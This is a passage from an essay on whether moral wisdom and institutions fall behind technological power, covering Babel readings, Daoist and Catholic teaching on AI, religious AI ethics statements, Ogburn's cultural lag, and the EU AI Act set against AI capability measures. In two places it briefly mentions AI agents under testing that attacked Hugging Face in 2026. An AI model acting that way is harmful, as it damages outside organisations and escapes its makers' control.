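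The same survey reports an unusual suggestion by Gersonides, a fourteenth-century philosopher, that God scattered people so a single natural disaster could not wipe out humanity. On this reading, the builders had done nothing wicked, and the danger lay in having everyone in one place.

Other readers object to the builders' uniformity. Held (2017), in *The Babel story is about the dangers of uniformity*, follows the Netziv, a nineteenth-century rabbi, who noticed that Genesis reports that everyone used the same words but not what the words were. The Netziv inferred that the sameness itself troubled God. He imagined rulers who let nobody leave, for fear that people elsewhere would start to think differently, and who used the tower to watch the residents. Middleton notes that an Assyrian king boasted in an inscription of making all peoples "speak one speech", and that such inscriptions often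 mention a single language alongside building, fame and empire.

In the preceding chapter, Babel is where the hunter Nimrod's kingdom began. But the story's nine verses mention no king, guards or forced labor, so this reading also depends on the reader's assumptions. In a study reported by The Christian Century, Theodore Hiebert sees the settlers as bold but harmless and the variety of cultures as part of God's plan. Middleton disagrees but concedes that "no interpretation is strictly required".

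Technology does have a place in the Babel story. In The Rabbi Sacks Legacy's *A Story of Heaven and Earth*, Jonathan Sacks, formerly Britain's chief rabbi, remarked on its "unusual attention" to brick-making. The details are accurate. Oshima and Gruseke (2022) note in *The Tower of Babel* that King Nebuchadnezzar described building the walls of his ziggurat from fired brick and bitumen. Bible Odyssey's *The Tower of Babel* dates the fired-brick casing of Babylon's tower to the seventh century BC and says the story probably comes from after the Jewish exile in Babylon. An Israelite author used to stone may have mentioned the bricks because they were foreign. Middleton wonders whether he was also mocking them, since the Hebrew words for "brick" and "bitumen" sound almost like the words for the proper materials.

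Some modern readers give technology a much larger part in the story of Babel. The American thinker Leon Kass, who wrote about the story in *The American Scholar* (1989), took Babel to stand for the "universal, technological, secular City", in a passage quoted in the newsletter *What's in a Name*. Plough's *Tech Cities of the Bible* treats the story as an example of innovation encouraging people to rebel against God, and Pope Leo XIV has used Babel in his teaching on AI. The verse that best supports these readings is God's remark that nothing will now be impossible for the builders, which does sound like fear of unlimited power.

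However, God attributes that power to their having one language, and he takes the language away. He leaves them the bricks, the kilns and the knowledge of how to use them, which would be a strange remedy if the author thought the technique was the danger. A defender of Kass could reasonably answer that language is itself a tool, and the one large projects most depend on. But then the story is mainly about large-scale cooperation, whatever people use it to build.

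The version of the Babel story that best fits a warning about technology comes from the *Pirkei de-Rabbi Eliezer*, a rabbinic work written more than a thousand years after the exile. In the passage on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, the tower is seven mils (about four miles) high, with one ramp for workers going up and another for those coming down. If a man fell to his death, nobody took any notice, but if a brick fell, the builders sat down and wept, wondering when they would get another. These details, none of which appear in Genesis, show a project that has corrupted its builders' sense of what matters.

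### The gardener who would not use a lever

The *Zhuangzi*, a collection of Daoist writings mostly from the fourth to the second century BC, tells a story about a humbler device in its twelfth chapter. In James Legge's translation (*Heaven and Earth*, Chinese Text Project), Zigong, a disciple of Confucius, sees an old man watering his vegetables. The man goes down to a well, fills a jar and carries it back in his arms, which takes great effort and achieves little. Zigong tells him about the well-sweep, a wooden lever, heavy at one end and light at the other, that can water a hundred plots in a day.

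The gardener already knows about it and would be ashamed to use it. His teacher told him that clever devices lead to "subtle doings", which lead to "a scheming mind". A person with such a mind loses his simplicity, his spirit becomes unsettled, and the Dao, the way of nature that Daoists try to live by, no longer stays with him.

Krajewska (2012), in *The Notion of the Machine Heart (ji xin 機心) in the Zhuangzi*, translates *ji xin*, the phrase for the scheming mind, as "machine heart". *Ji* meant the trigger of a crossbow and, by extension, whatever sets things in motion. The sinologist A. C. Graham read the passage as a metaphor for a person's spiritual attitude. Krajewska accepts this as possible but argues that the author also meant the remarks about tools literally.

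If she is right, the gardener adds something that the other four authors leave out. He thinks that using a tool can itself make a person less wise, so each gain in power can widen the gap between power and wisdom by reducing wisdom too, whereas the usual warning treats the two as separate. In the *Phaedrus*, Plato has an Egyptian king make a similar complaint about writing. The gardener's claim would be a serious addition to premise 2 if it were true, but his only evidence is that he heard it from his teacher.

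He uses a jar and has dug channels for the water, so he must think that some tools do not harm the mind, but he gives no rule for telling which. Zigong had learned from Confucius that the sage's way is to get a large result from a little effort, and he is so shaken that he walks thirty *li*, about ten miles, before he recovers. Confucius is less impressed when he hears about the meeting. In Legge's version, he says that the man only pretends to practise an ancient art, and that he looks after what is inside him and neglects what is outside.

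### What each fault would require

Suppose a town has just learned to make swords. Protagoras would let the smiths keep working, teach every child to be just, and severely punish anyone who could not learn justice. The chorus in *Antigone* would also keep the smiths, but would banish any swordsman who broke the law. *Enoch* holds that the smiths should never have learned the trade. That advice is useful only before people learn to make swords, and in *Enoch* they do learn, and the Flood follows.

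The remedy for Babel depends on what the reader thinks went wrong. If the fault was pride, the townspeople need humility. If it was uniformity, they need several independent towns, so that no ruler controls all the weapons. If Gersonides was right, they should spread out even if they are humble and free.

The gardener would refuse to carry a sword even in a town where nobody would misuse one, because he thinks having it would change him. Neither better laws nor keeping the smiths' methods secret would answer his objection.

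These five traditions and authors did not independently reach the same conclusion. They blame a lack of virtue, individual rashness, forbidden knowledge, something at Babel that readers still dispute, and damage to character. Independent agreement among them would have deserved some attention, even though none of them offers evidence in the modern sense. Some of their remedies also conflict. For example, Protagoras recommends teaching everyone the same standards of justice, which is uncomfortably close to what the Netziv feared.

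The stories of Prometheus and Babel, the two that people are most likely to mention together, disagree most plainly. In Protagoras' fable, people perish when they scatter, and Zeus gives them what they need to live together. In Genesis, God scatters people who already live together. People could cite the fable in favor of a single world authority over AI and Babel against one.

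## Religious teaching on technological power and AI

The ancient stories leave unclear what wisdom people lack and why. Catholic writers have tried to explain both since the Second World War, and popes have built up the explanation by quoting one another and a few earlier thinkers. Leo XIV applied it to AI in *Magnifica humanitas* (2026), his first encyclical, or formal teaching letter. Leaders of other religions agree with much of what he wants done about AI, though often for different reasons.

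### A bigger soul

The French philosopher Henri Bergson, who came from a Jewish family and later felt drawn to Catholicism, gave this warning in *The Two Sources of Morality and Religion* (1932). He thought of tools as extensions of the body. He wrote that engines burning coal and oil had made that body enormous, and that it now "calls for a bigger soul" because the soul inside it had stayed the same size and could no longer direct it.

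By this he meant a love for all humanity, not only one's own group, and he thought the great mystics had shown that it was possible. He hoped machines would free people from hunger and did not want to abolish them, but he complained that industry was producing luxuries while many people had too little to eat. The image covers only part of moral wisdom, because someone with boundless sympathy can still fail to foresee that a dam will burst.

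Romano Guardini, an Italian-born priest who taught in Germany, wrote about power after living under the Nazis, who had abolished his professorship in Berlin. In *The End of the Modern World* (1950) he argued that contemporary man "has not been trained to use power well". He thought people had come to assume that any increase in power was progress, so they no longer asked what it was for. They justified using it by "alleged necessity", meaning usefulness or security, and never saw themselves as making a choice. A company reasons this way when it builds a risky AI system because a rival would otherwise build it first.

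Guardini's diagnosis is more hopeful than General Bradley's description of people as "ethical infants", because untrained adults can learn. But some necessities are real. A country whose neighbour is arming has fewer options, and a treaty might help it more than any amount of training.

Martin Luther King Jr. wrote of "guided missiles and misguided men" in *Strength to Love* (1963), a collection of sermons, and by 2026 people were applying the line to AI. In his 1964 Nobel lecture, he blamed the world's troubles on "ethical infantilism", a phrase very close to Bradley's. Unlike Bradley, he listed racial injustice, poverty and war as those troubles. He said the world already had the resources to end poverty and lacked only the will, which makes poverty a clear case of power outrunning moral wisdom.

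King also wanted people to train in nonviolence by studying it and experimenting with it in every kind of conflict, including conflicts between nations. He relied on legal change as well as better character. His movement had spent years demanding laws, and the United States had passed the Civil Rights Act five months before he spoke.

### The Council and Paul VI

A year later the Second Vatican Council (1965), a meeting of the world's Catholic bishops, issued *Gaudium et spes*, its statement on the Church and the modern world. The bishops wrote that the future of the world "stands in peril unless wiser men are forthcoming". They described wisdom as drawing the mind to seek and love what is true and good, so being wise means wanting the right things as well as knowing them. They traced the imbalances of the modern world to an imbalance in the human heart. A person, they wrote, "often does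 what he would not, and fails to do what he would". President Truman similarly regretted that people cannot put their moral thinking into practice.

The bishops added that many nations with fewer economic goods are "quite rich in wisdom" and have much to offer others. This complicates premise 2, that moral wisdom falls behind technological power. If some of the most powerful countries have less wisdom than poorer ones, they could narrow the gap between their power and their wisdom by listening to those countries as well as by improving themselves. The bishops gave no examples, though, and a poor country isn't necessarily wiser than a rich one.

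Pope Paul VI (1970) addressed the Food and Agriculture Organization, the United Nations body that works against hunger, on its twenty-fifth anniversary. He praised its achievements and boldness but warned that the most extraordinary scientific and economic advances would turn against man unless moral and social progress accompanied them. His audience used technology to feed the hungry, so he can hardly have meant that they should use less of it.

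His sentence links premise 2 to premise 3, the step from power unmatched by wisdom to ruin. Because it sets no date, nobody could refute it by pointing to years in which nothing went badly wrong. It is best read as a statement of what progress requires, which is how both Francis and Leo XIV have quoted it.

### The technocratic paradigm

In *Laudato si'* (2015), an encyclical mainly about the environment, Pope Francis drew on Guardini more than any earlier pope had. He had gone to Germany in 1986 to work on a thesis about Guardini, which he never finished. He begins his discussion of technology with gratitude for medicine, engineering and communications, and finds beauty in aircraft and skyscrapers. He then repeats Guardini's point that people have not learned to use power well, and says that responsibility, values and conscience have not developed along with technology.

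Francis thought the deeper problem was what he called the technocratic paradigm, the habit of deciding personal and social questions only by efficiency, control and profit. In his account, it starts as a way of seeing the world as "something formless, completely open to manipulation", whereas earlier people had taken what nature allowed. The attitude then spreads from science to the economy and politics. Each specialist sees a small part of the whole, and nobody is responsible for the rest. When something goes wrong, people look for a technical remedy to that one problem, so the habit that caused it survives.

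If Francis is right, wisdom not only lags behind technology but weakens as people rely on technology. The gardener in the *Zhuangzi* made a similar complaint when he refused to use a lever. Francis's version is stronger because it also considers how technology changes people's surroundings. Francis denied that technological products are neutral, since they "create a framework" that shapes how people live, often in the interests of powerful groups. For example, if a town is rebuilt around the car and the shops move to the ring road, a resident may buy a car even though she would still rather walk.

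Francis's argument contains an unresolved tension. He says it is now "inconceivable" to use technology as a mere instrument, and hard to use it at all without being dominated by its logic. A few paragraphs later he says that people are free to limit and direct it. His examples of success are modest, such as cooperatives of small producers that adopt cleaner methods. He probably meant the first claim to describe how strong the habit is, because otherwise he would have had little reason to ask anyone to change it.

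Francis also doubted that laws would be enough. He argued that when a culture is corrupt and no longer believes in objective truth, people see laws "as arbitrary impositions or obstacles to be avoided". This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to close the governance gap without closing the wisdom gap. Laws can work even on people who lack wisdom, but somebody has to want them, pay for them and obey them. Yet Francis still asked governments for firm measures to protect small producers, and for restraints on those with more money and power. Laws can protect people while a culture is changing, and sometimes they help to change it.

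Francis asked for a "bold cultural revolution" and said that people needed to slow down, but that nobody wanted to return to the Stone Age. He admitted that Christians bore some of the blame because they had often handed on a "Promethean vision of mastery over the world" when they should have taught people to look after it.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from its offices for doctrine and for culture, applied this teaching to AI. The ethicist Alexander Filipović, in an essay also called *Antiqua et nova*, describes the note as a summary and overall draft of what popes and Vatican authorities had already said on the subject. The note is less sweeping than *Laudato si'*. The Vatican offices wanted people to judge each application of AI in its context, by whether it promotes human dignity and the common good. They acknowledged that the effects may not be predictable at the start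 and wanted every level of society to respond as the effects become clearer.

Waiting for effects to become clear is reasonable for a tutoring program or a tool for reading X-rays, but much riskier for a system that could do irreversible harm the first time it fails. Judging applications one at a time can also miss harm they cause together, which Francis had worried about.

### Two building projects

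Pope Leo XIV signed the encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII published *Rerum novarum*, his encyclical on labour and capital. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) links the signing date to the earlier encyclical. On 16 May, Leo XIV set up a commission on AI that brings together seven Vatican institutions, according to *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* (2026). He presented the encyclical on 25 May alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Shafiabady, von Guttner Sporzynski and Cornish report in *Pope Leo warns of AI's risks to humanity in his first encyclical* that Olah acknowledged that companies like his need moral direction.

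Near the beginning, Leo contrasts Babel with the Jerusalem of Nehemiah. In the Bible, Nehemiah is a Jewish official at the Persian court who returns to Jerusalem in the fifth century BC and finds its walls in ruins. Priests, goldsmiths, perfume-makers, merchants and one man's daughters each repair a section, often the one nearest their homes. When the poor complain that they have had to pledge their fields and children to the rich for food, Nehemiah makes the creditors give the property back.

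Leo's comparison of Babel and Jerusalem is evidence against the charge that religious warnings are hostile to technology, because both stories are about building and he approves of the building of Jerusalem. The comparison also does not depend on the disputed question of whether bricks or language were to blame at Babel. The two groups of builders differ in their purpose and in who shares the work and the benefit.

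Nehemiah is a less comfortable model for governing AI than he first appears. He was a governor with the Persian king's backing, so the shared work depended on an empire. He told his opponents that they had no share in Jerusalem, and later cursed and beat men who had married foreign women, partly because their children could not speak the language of Judah. That is awkward for anyone who objects to Babel's single language. The story still supports Leo's point about shared work, but it leaves open who counts as a neighbour.

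### Partial understanding, slow rules and few deciders

All three gaps appear in *Magnifica humanitas*. Leo describes the wisdom gap by taking up Guardini's complaint that people are not trained for power and quoting Paul VI's warning. He also says that the people who make AI systems only partly understand them, and that norms develop more slowly than the technology, a kind of delay that the sociologist William Ogburn called cultural lag. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, made much the same points about understanding and norms three months earlier, without religious argument.

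Considering the gaps together matters because each one makes the others harder to close. Legislators struggle to write rules for systems that even the makers cannot fully explain. A wise maker would hold back in such a case, but one who thinks only of efficiency or profit will treat missing rules as permission.

In his remark about alignment, Leo objects that a few people decide which purposes and values AI systems will follow, a point technical writers can miss. Success at alignment, which engineers often treat as the solution to dangerous AI, would make it more urgent to settle who chooses those purposes, because aligned systems are only as good as the purposes people give them. If every AI agent did exactly what its makers intended, an incident like the attack on Hugging Face would no longer happen, but the makers would have more power than before.

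Letting more people choose does not guarantee a better choice, since majorities can want cruel things. The objection is stronger as a point about fairness than about safety. People whose work, schooling or medical care will depend on these systems have a claim to be heard even if a small group of experts would decide more wisely.

The word "disarm" attracted more attention than any other in the encyclical. The American bishops' conference (USCCB) used it in the headline of its report, *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*. Leo had used the word broadly before. A few days after becoming pope in 2025, he asked journalists to disarm their words, and he did not mean that they should stop writing. Disarming AI likewise means removing the capacity or the willingness to use it for domination, which need not mean giving it up.

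Military disarmament suggests why this would be difficult. The side that disarms first takes a risk unless it can check that the others are following, which is why Bradley wanted inspectors for atomic energy. Inspectors can count missiles in a silo, but software is easier to copy and hide, and the same AI model may help one user repair a network and another break into it. Nehemiah's builders, who worked with one hand and held a weapon in the other, faced a simpler version of the problem.

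### Who "humanity" is

One objection to the whole tradition is that talk of "humanity" hides who holds the power. A preacher who says that humanity has become too powerful for its own good includes both the owner of a data centre and the miner who digs the metal for it, though the miner may reasonably object that he has not become powerful.

Francis had already written in *Laudato si'* that modern abilities "have given us tremendous power", but he then specified that they had given it to those with the knowledge, and especially the money, to use them. He asked who held this power and called it extremely risky for a small part of humanity to have it.

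Leo keeps the word "humanity", which is in the encyclical's title, but he also writes several times about the people and companies that hold the power. USCCB reports that Anna Rowlands, a theologian at the launch, asked how people could resist "distorting concentrations of power in the hands of the few". Another speaker, Leocadie Lushombo, said AI "can very easily be colonial" and pointed to Leo's criticism of mining industries in poorer countries that supply minerals for data centres and other AI infrastructure.

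This is a good answer to the objection, because "humanity" can name everyone whose good is at stake without implying that everyone is equally to blame. The distinction also affects the remedy. If a few companies hold most of the power, limiting what they may do will help more than teaching the public to be wiser, although their leaders could still benefit from Guardini's training. The answer is less complete for harms from ordinary use, where millions of people each contribute a little and no company intends the result.

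### Critics and defenders of the encyclical

UnHerd's *Pope Leo's encyclical fails to tackle the AI threat* (2026) faults Leo XIV for being too polite about concentrated power. Leo XIII attacked a "small number of very rich men" in 1891, and Pius XI wrote of a "despotic economic dictatorship" in 1931. The critic finds the new encyclical more restrained, and more like a beginning than a definitive statement. The complaint has some force, because readers who aren't told which owners are being criticised can assume the criticism is meant for someone else. But it concerns Leo XIV's tone more than his position, and Rowlands and Lushombo evidently found the criticism of concentrated power without difficulty.

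Catholic thinkers have long taught that the human intellect grasps the essence of things, while AI only joins one piece of data to another. The same UnHerd critic considers Leo's treatment of this distinction too brief and hazy to affect the debate about whether AI could be conscious. That may be so, but the warning about power does not depend on that debate, because an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers does the same damage whether or not it is conscious.

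Other critics thought Leo had tried to do too much, or had not done what they expected. First Things' *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?* calls the encyclical, at nearly 43,000 words, a "sprawling effort", but agrees with Leo that AI faces alarmingly few restraints. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *What the Vatican gets right, and wrong, about AI*, readers expected the encyclical to unify Catholic thought on AI, as *Rerum novarum* had done for labour and capital. Leo had encouraged this expectation through his choice of name and the encyclical's subtitle.

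National Catholic Register's *‘A Hopeful Document’* gathered praise from Catholics who work on AI. They liked Leo's account of how people should relate to technology and his use of older principles such as subsidiarity, which means leaving decisions to the smallest or most local body that can handle them. Subsidiarity helps more directly with a school's choice of software than with a frontier AI model that people in every country can use, because the smallest body able to handle decisions about such a model may be an international one.

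Leo Magazine's *Magnifica Humanitas: The Encyclical That Almost Said No* criticised both the "popesplainers" who defended every word of the encyclical and the familiar critics who found either too much dogma in it or too little. It said that neither side paid much attention to how people should respond to AI. It also mentioned a rumour that Pope Leo had written the encyclical with the help of AI. It said there was very little concrete evidence for this, but that the rumour reflected how impersonal the writing was.

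### Other religions and the Rome Call

Religious leaders have agreed on one text about AI, the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, launched it in February 2020, with Microsoft and IBM among the first signatories. The text sets out six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz of Israel's Chief Rabbinate Council and Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, a Muslim jurist who heads the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, joined in January 2023. Sixteen more signatories joined in July 2024 at a meeting in Hiroshima with representatives of eleven religions, including Buddhism.

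The organisers chose Hiroshima because of what the atomic bomb had done there. The Rome Call, the text the leaders signed, contains little that belongs to any one religion. Its ethical section begins from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which says that all people are born free and equal in dignity and rights. This is why a rabbi, a sheikh, a Buddhist priest and a software company could all accept it. It also limits what their agreement proves, because they may share a conclusion for entirely different reasons, and the principles are general enough that two signatories could disagree about almost any particular system. The Rome Call is also not legally binding.

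American evangelicals published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in 2019 through the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention. Like Francis, they denied that the use of AI is morally neutral. They also held, as Leo later did, that developers should not set the norms for AI alone, and they said the same of governments.

The evangelicals were more permissive than Francis on war. They thought AI might save lives in combat and protect civilians, and they accepted lethal uses of AI as long as humans oversaw or reviewed them. Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to kill a human being, and he wanted an eventual ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Both positions rule out a weapon that nobody supervises, but they could differ on one that selects its own targets while an officer watches a screen and has a few seconds to object.

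The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom has proposed a Buddhist standard that requires any ethical use of AI to aim at reducing suffering. Facial recognition, for example, would be acceptable only if its supporters could show that it reduced suffering. Like the precautionary principle, this standard puts the burden of proof on those who want to use the technology. It also gives humans a less special place than Catholic teaching does, because animals suffer too. Francis condemned needless cruelty to animals, but he rejected the idea that a human being is simply "one being among others".

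Patriarch Bartholomew of Constantinople, the most senior Orthodox bishop, has focused on self-restraint. *Laudato si'* reports his view that environmental problems have spiritual roots, so solving them requires a change in people as well as technology. He recommends asceticism, the deliberate practice of doing without, and describes it as learning to give and not simply to give up. He was speaking of the environment rather than AI, but of all these teachers he comes closest to saying how someone might learn restraint, which, like any skill, has to be practised on small things first.

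### Which claims depend on God

Much of this teaching does not depend on religious premises. Evidence would settle, for believers and atheists alike, whether makers understand their systems, whether rules arrive late and whether a few companies decide what AI is for. Guardini's claim that people have had no training in using power is also an ordinary claim about upbringing and institutions. Popes tend to assert it and point to atomic bombs and totalitarian regimes. These examples show that people have used power terribly, but not that wisdom has failed to grow since.

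The Catholic account of human dignity depends on a religious belief. *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI* (Su, 2026) explains that for Pope Leo, human beings are made in the image of God and are embodied, relational, emotional creatures with a conscience, who cannot be all this without being vulnerable and mortal. Secular readers can accept the rest of this description without the image of God, and can share the concern for dignity, which the Universal Declaration of Human Rights expresses without mentioning God. But they need another reason to think that every human being has dignity, however weak or unproductive, and that a machine never does.

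Francis thought that laws fail where people stop believing in objective moral truth, and he connected that truth with faith. But many philosophers believe in objective moral truth without believing in God. The Council taught that every person has a conscience, and that Christians join others in searching for truth through it. In its view, a nonbeliever can become wiser, although people come to appreciate God's plan only through the gift of the Holy Spirit.

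Sin is the religious premise with the largest practical consequences. The Council taught that sin has damaged human freedom itself and that a person cannot overcome evil by himself. If that is true, education can help but cannot fully close the gap between power and wisdom, and any plan for AI that relies on people eventually becoming good enough is unsafe. A secular reader of Guardini can hope that good schools, honest institutions and a few generations of practice will close the gap. But someone who doubts the doctrine could still conclude from history alone that such a plan is unsafe, and want inspectors for the same reason.

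## Do morals and institutions fall behind technology?

People who say that moral wisdom grows more slowly than technological power (premise 2) often point to laws that came too late. A late law suggests a governance gap but not necessarily a wisdom gap, so laws and morals need separate tests. It is easier to start with laws because the dates they were passed are known.

### Ogburn and the injured workers

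In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn proposed a way to measure the delay. He distinguished material culture, such as houses, machines and raw materials, from adaptive culture, the laws, customs and beliefs through which people adjust to material conditions. Material culture often changes first, and adaptive culture follows years later. Ogburn called this delay cultural lag, and Pope Leo XIV made a similar claim when he remarked that norms develop more slowly than technology. Ogburn didn't think the lag was inevitable. A society could in principle adjust its laws before a new machine arrived, with a great deal of planning and foresight.

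He tested the idea on accidents at work in the United States. When people worked with hand tools, accidents were few, and courts handled them under the law of negligence. If a vicious bull got loose and gored a man, the court looked for the person at fault and made him pay. Factories and railways then made injuries common. An injured worker could still sue, but his employer had three strong defences: that the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, that he had been careless himself, or that a fellow worker had been careless. In New York in the first decade of the twentieth century, insurers paid out on only one in eight reported injuries, even though the state had passed a law to make employers more liable.

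Workers' compensation laws based payment on the injury instead of on finding who was at fault. No American state had such a law in force before 1910. Five had one by the beginning of 1912, and 42 of the 48 states had one by January 1922. Ogburn therefore dated the adjustment to about 1915.

The beginning of the lag was harder to date because nobody had counted the early accidents, so Ogburn estimated them. About 3.5 million men worked in manufacturing, mining, transport and trade in 1870. He applied a death rate of about one per thousand, based on figures for 1913, which gave 3,500 deaths that year. He concluded that the country had needed compensation laws since some time between 1850 and 1870, which made the lag about half a century. He used the same method to estimate 300,000 deaths between 1870 and 1910, though he admitted that the true rate in the earlier years might have been higher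 or lower.

In Ogburn's own account of the law's "lag", judges were changing the law as industry grew, but in the employers' favour. The defence that blamed a fellow worker came from court cases of 1837 in England and 1841 in the United States. Courts later struck down early compensation laws in Maryland, Montana and New York. Germany and Austria had compensation laws in the 1880s, roughly thirty years before most American states. They were industrial countries too, so the technology cannot explain why the Americans took so much longer. Ogburn recognised that people who benefit from existing conditions tend to resist changing them, and employers who did not pay for injuries had little reason to hurry.

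### Who decides that a law is late

Calling a law late assumes that it should have followed the technology. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of why Ogburn's idea lasted so long, reports that critics attacked the idea as subjective. It also reports that the idea appealed to social scientists who wanted to appear impartial while taking sides, and that interest in it revived briefly when atomic power arrived.

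In Ogburn's example, the date when the lag begins depends on a moral judgement. He thought it unjust that workers should bear the whole cost of injuries that came mostly from the nature of modern industry. A mill owner in 1880 who believed that his workers had freely accepted the risk would have seen no lag in the same accident figures.

Sometimes a law should stay the same when technology changes. Suppose someone invents a loom that a child of eight can operate as well as an adult. A manufacturer could call the town's law against child labour outdated, but the town would be wiser to keep it and not let children run the loom. Arguments about AI and copyright have the same form. A company that wants to train a model on novels may say that the law is out of date, while the novelists say that it still serves its purpose.

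People who use Ogburn's idea can answer this objection by naming the harm that the delay causes. Ogburn did this when he counted injured people who received little or no compensation. Anyone who agrees that this was bad can then argue about the dates without first agreeing that laws must always follow machines.

### AI law and AI capability

The European Union's AI Act is a good test of whether institutions fall behind technology, because it covers many uses of AI and took effect in stages. The table sets the Act's timeline beside a measure of AI capability called the time horizon, published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

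| Date | EU AI Act | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | |
| March 2023 | Negotiations continue | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) |
| August 2024 | The law enters into force | |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for makers of new general-purpose models | 214 minutes (GPT-5) |
| February 2026 | | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| March 2026 | | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |
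| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models | |
| December 2027 | Postponed duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring | |
| August 2028 | Postponed duties begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products | |

The 2023 and 2025 figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the Opus 4.6 figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the postponements are in a law that took effect on 27 July 2026.

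A model with a four-hour time horizon on METR's measure fails half the time on four-hour tasks, which would be unacceptable in most jobs. Bengio and colleagues' figure of half an hour is much lower because it describes tasks that systems complete reliably. METR's tasks are mostly software work with a clear right answer, unlike running a school or calming an angry customer. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. It also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present set of tasks, so the last figure shows only that the model had reached the limit of what those tasks can measure.

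The Commission gained its new powers about three years and five months after the release of GPT-4. That was quick compared with the half-century that American workers waited. But the time horizon of leading models grew more than 250-fold between March 2023 and March 2026, a much greater change than American industry went through between 1870 and 1915. Legislators may write rules for current models and end up applying them to very different ones. This has already happened once, since the Commission's 2021 draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models and legislators added them during the negotiations.

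Duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to begin in August 2026 and now begin 16 months later. Anthropic says that the length of tasks AI models can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. If that continued, models would be handling tasks sixteen times as long at the end of the postponement as at the start. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. That is a reasonable excuse for one delay, but it also means that the institutions writing the standards had fallen behind the law, which was already behind the technology.

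None of this completes Ogburn's test, because a time horizon measures what a model can do, not the harm it does to people. Ogburn began his count when accidents had become numerous, long after the steam engine was invented.

### From capability to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is "normal" in the sense that it is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. They distinguish the invention of better AI methods, the development of useful products, and diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt a technology and rearrange their work around it. Diffusion is slow because organisations change slowly. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them, which took about forty years.

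Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish having tried AI from relying on it. A survey found that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that this use accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. If diffusion sets the pace, institutions have more time than METR's figures suggest. Institutions themselves cause some of the slowness. A hospital cannot simply hand its diagnoses to a new system, because regulators, insurers and its own doctors will want evidence first.

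Figures from 2026 partly support this view. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on the same Census question. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. By both measures of use, growth was steady but far slower than a doubling every four months.

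Individuals have adopted AI faster than firms, since they don't need organizational approval, and hundreds of millions of them use it every week. The bigger difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor is that some harms can happen before a technology diffuses. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so the attack didn't depend on any customer adopting them. Slow diffusion gives legislators time to deal with unfair hiring software or lost jobs, but much less time to deal with a model that is dangerous during testing or that one malicious user can turn to harm on the day of its release.

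### Cave dwellers in the city

Popular versions of the warning treat human nature as the part that lags. In *The Old Savage in the New Civilization* (1928), the American lawyer Raymond Fosdick asked whether unchanged human beings, the "old savage" of his title, could be trusted with the powers of the new civilisation. In a public conversation with his fellow biologist James Watson, Edward O. Wilson said that humans have Paleolithic emotions and godlike technology. Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson* and Harvard Gazette's *Wilson, Watson reflect on past* (2009) both reported the remark.

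Ogburn had already examined this argument in 1922, under the heading of the cave man in the modern city. He agreed that people are biologically much the same as they were in the last ice age. But he argued that this need not make them badly suited to modern life, because they can also adapt their culture to themselves. Someone who needs exercise, for example, can go to a gymnasium instead of hunting. He added that nobody knew much about the emotional life of cave dwellers, so comparing modern people with them was mostly guesswork.

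His reply is stronger against Wilson's first phrase than against the whole line. Old emotions can coexist with safe technology as long as institutions channel them well, but Wilson complained that the institutions are medieval. Wilson was also more hopeful than those who quote him usually mention. When the interviewer asked whether humanity would solve the crises of the next hundred years, he answered, "Yes, if we are honest and smart".

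### Daedalus and Icarus

Even if human nature stays the same, morals might change, because people can come to demand more of themselves and one another. Two British writers disagreed in the 1920s about whether science would push them to do so. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane thought it would in *Daedalus, or, Science and the Future* (1923), a talk he gave to a Cambridge society four years after the First World War, in which he had fought. He raised the objection himself that man armed with science is like a baby with a box of matches.

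Haldane answered that science makes old evils so much worse that people have to end them. Idealists had preached peace and world unity for centuries without success. Then chemists and engineers made war unbearably destructive, and governments formed the League of Nations, the first permanent international body meant to keep the peace. He expected industrial injustice to become just as self-defeating. He admitted that it might take another world war or two to convince the majority. Such a war, he wrote, could destroy the chance of world organisation for a couple of thousand years, which he considered a short time in geological terms.

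He also argued that new powers change which actions are good. People once admired patience in an epidemic as a religious virtue, but after they learned about hygiene, someone who did nothing deserved punishment. Better weapons had similarly turned patriotism from a virtue into a danger to the world. This complicates premise 2, because a society that became more patient and more patriotic would have improved by the old standard but become less fit for its new powers. It needs different virtues, not just more of the old ones.

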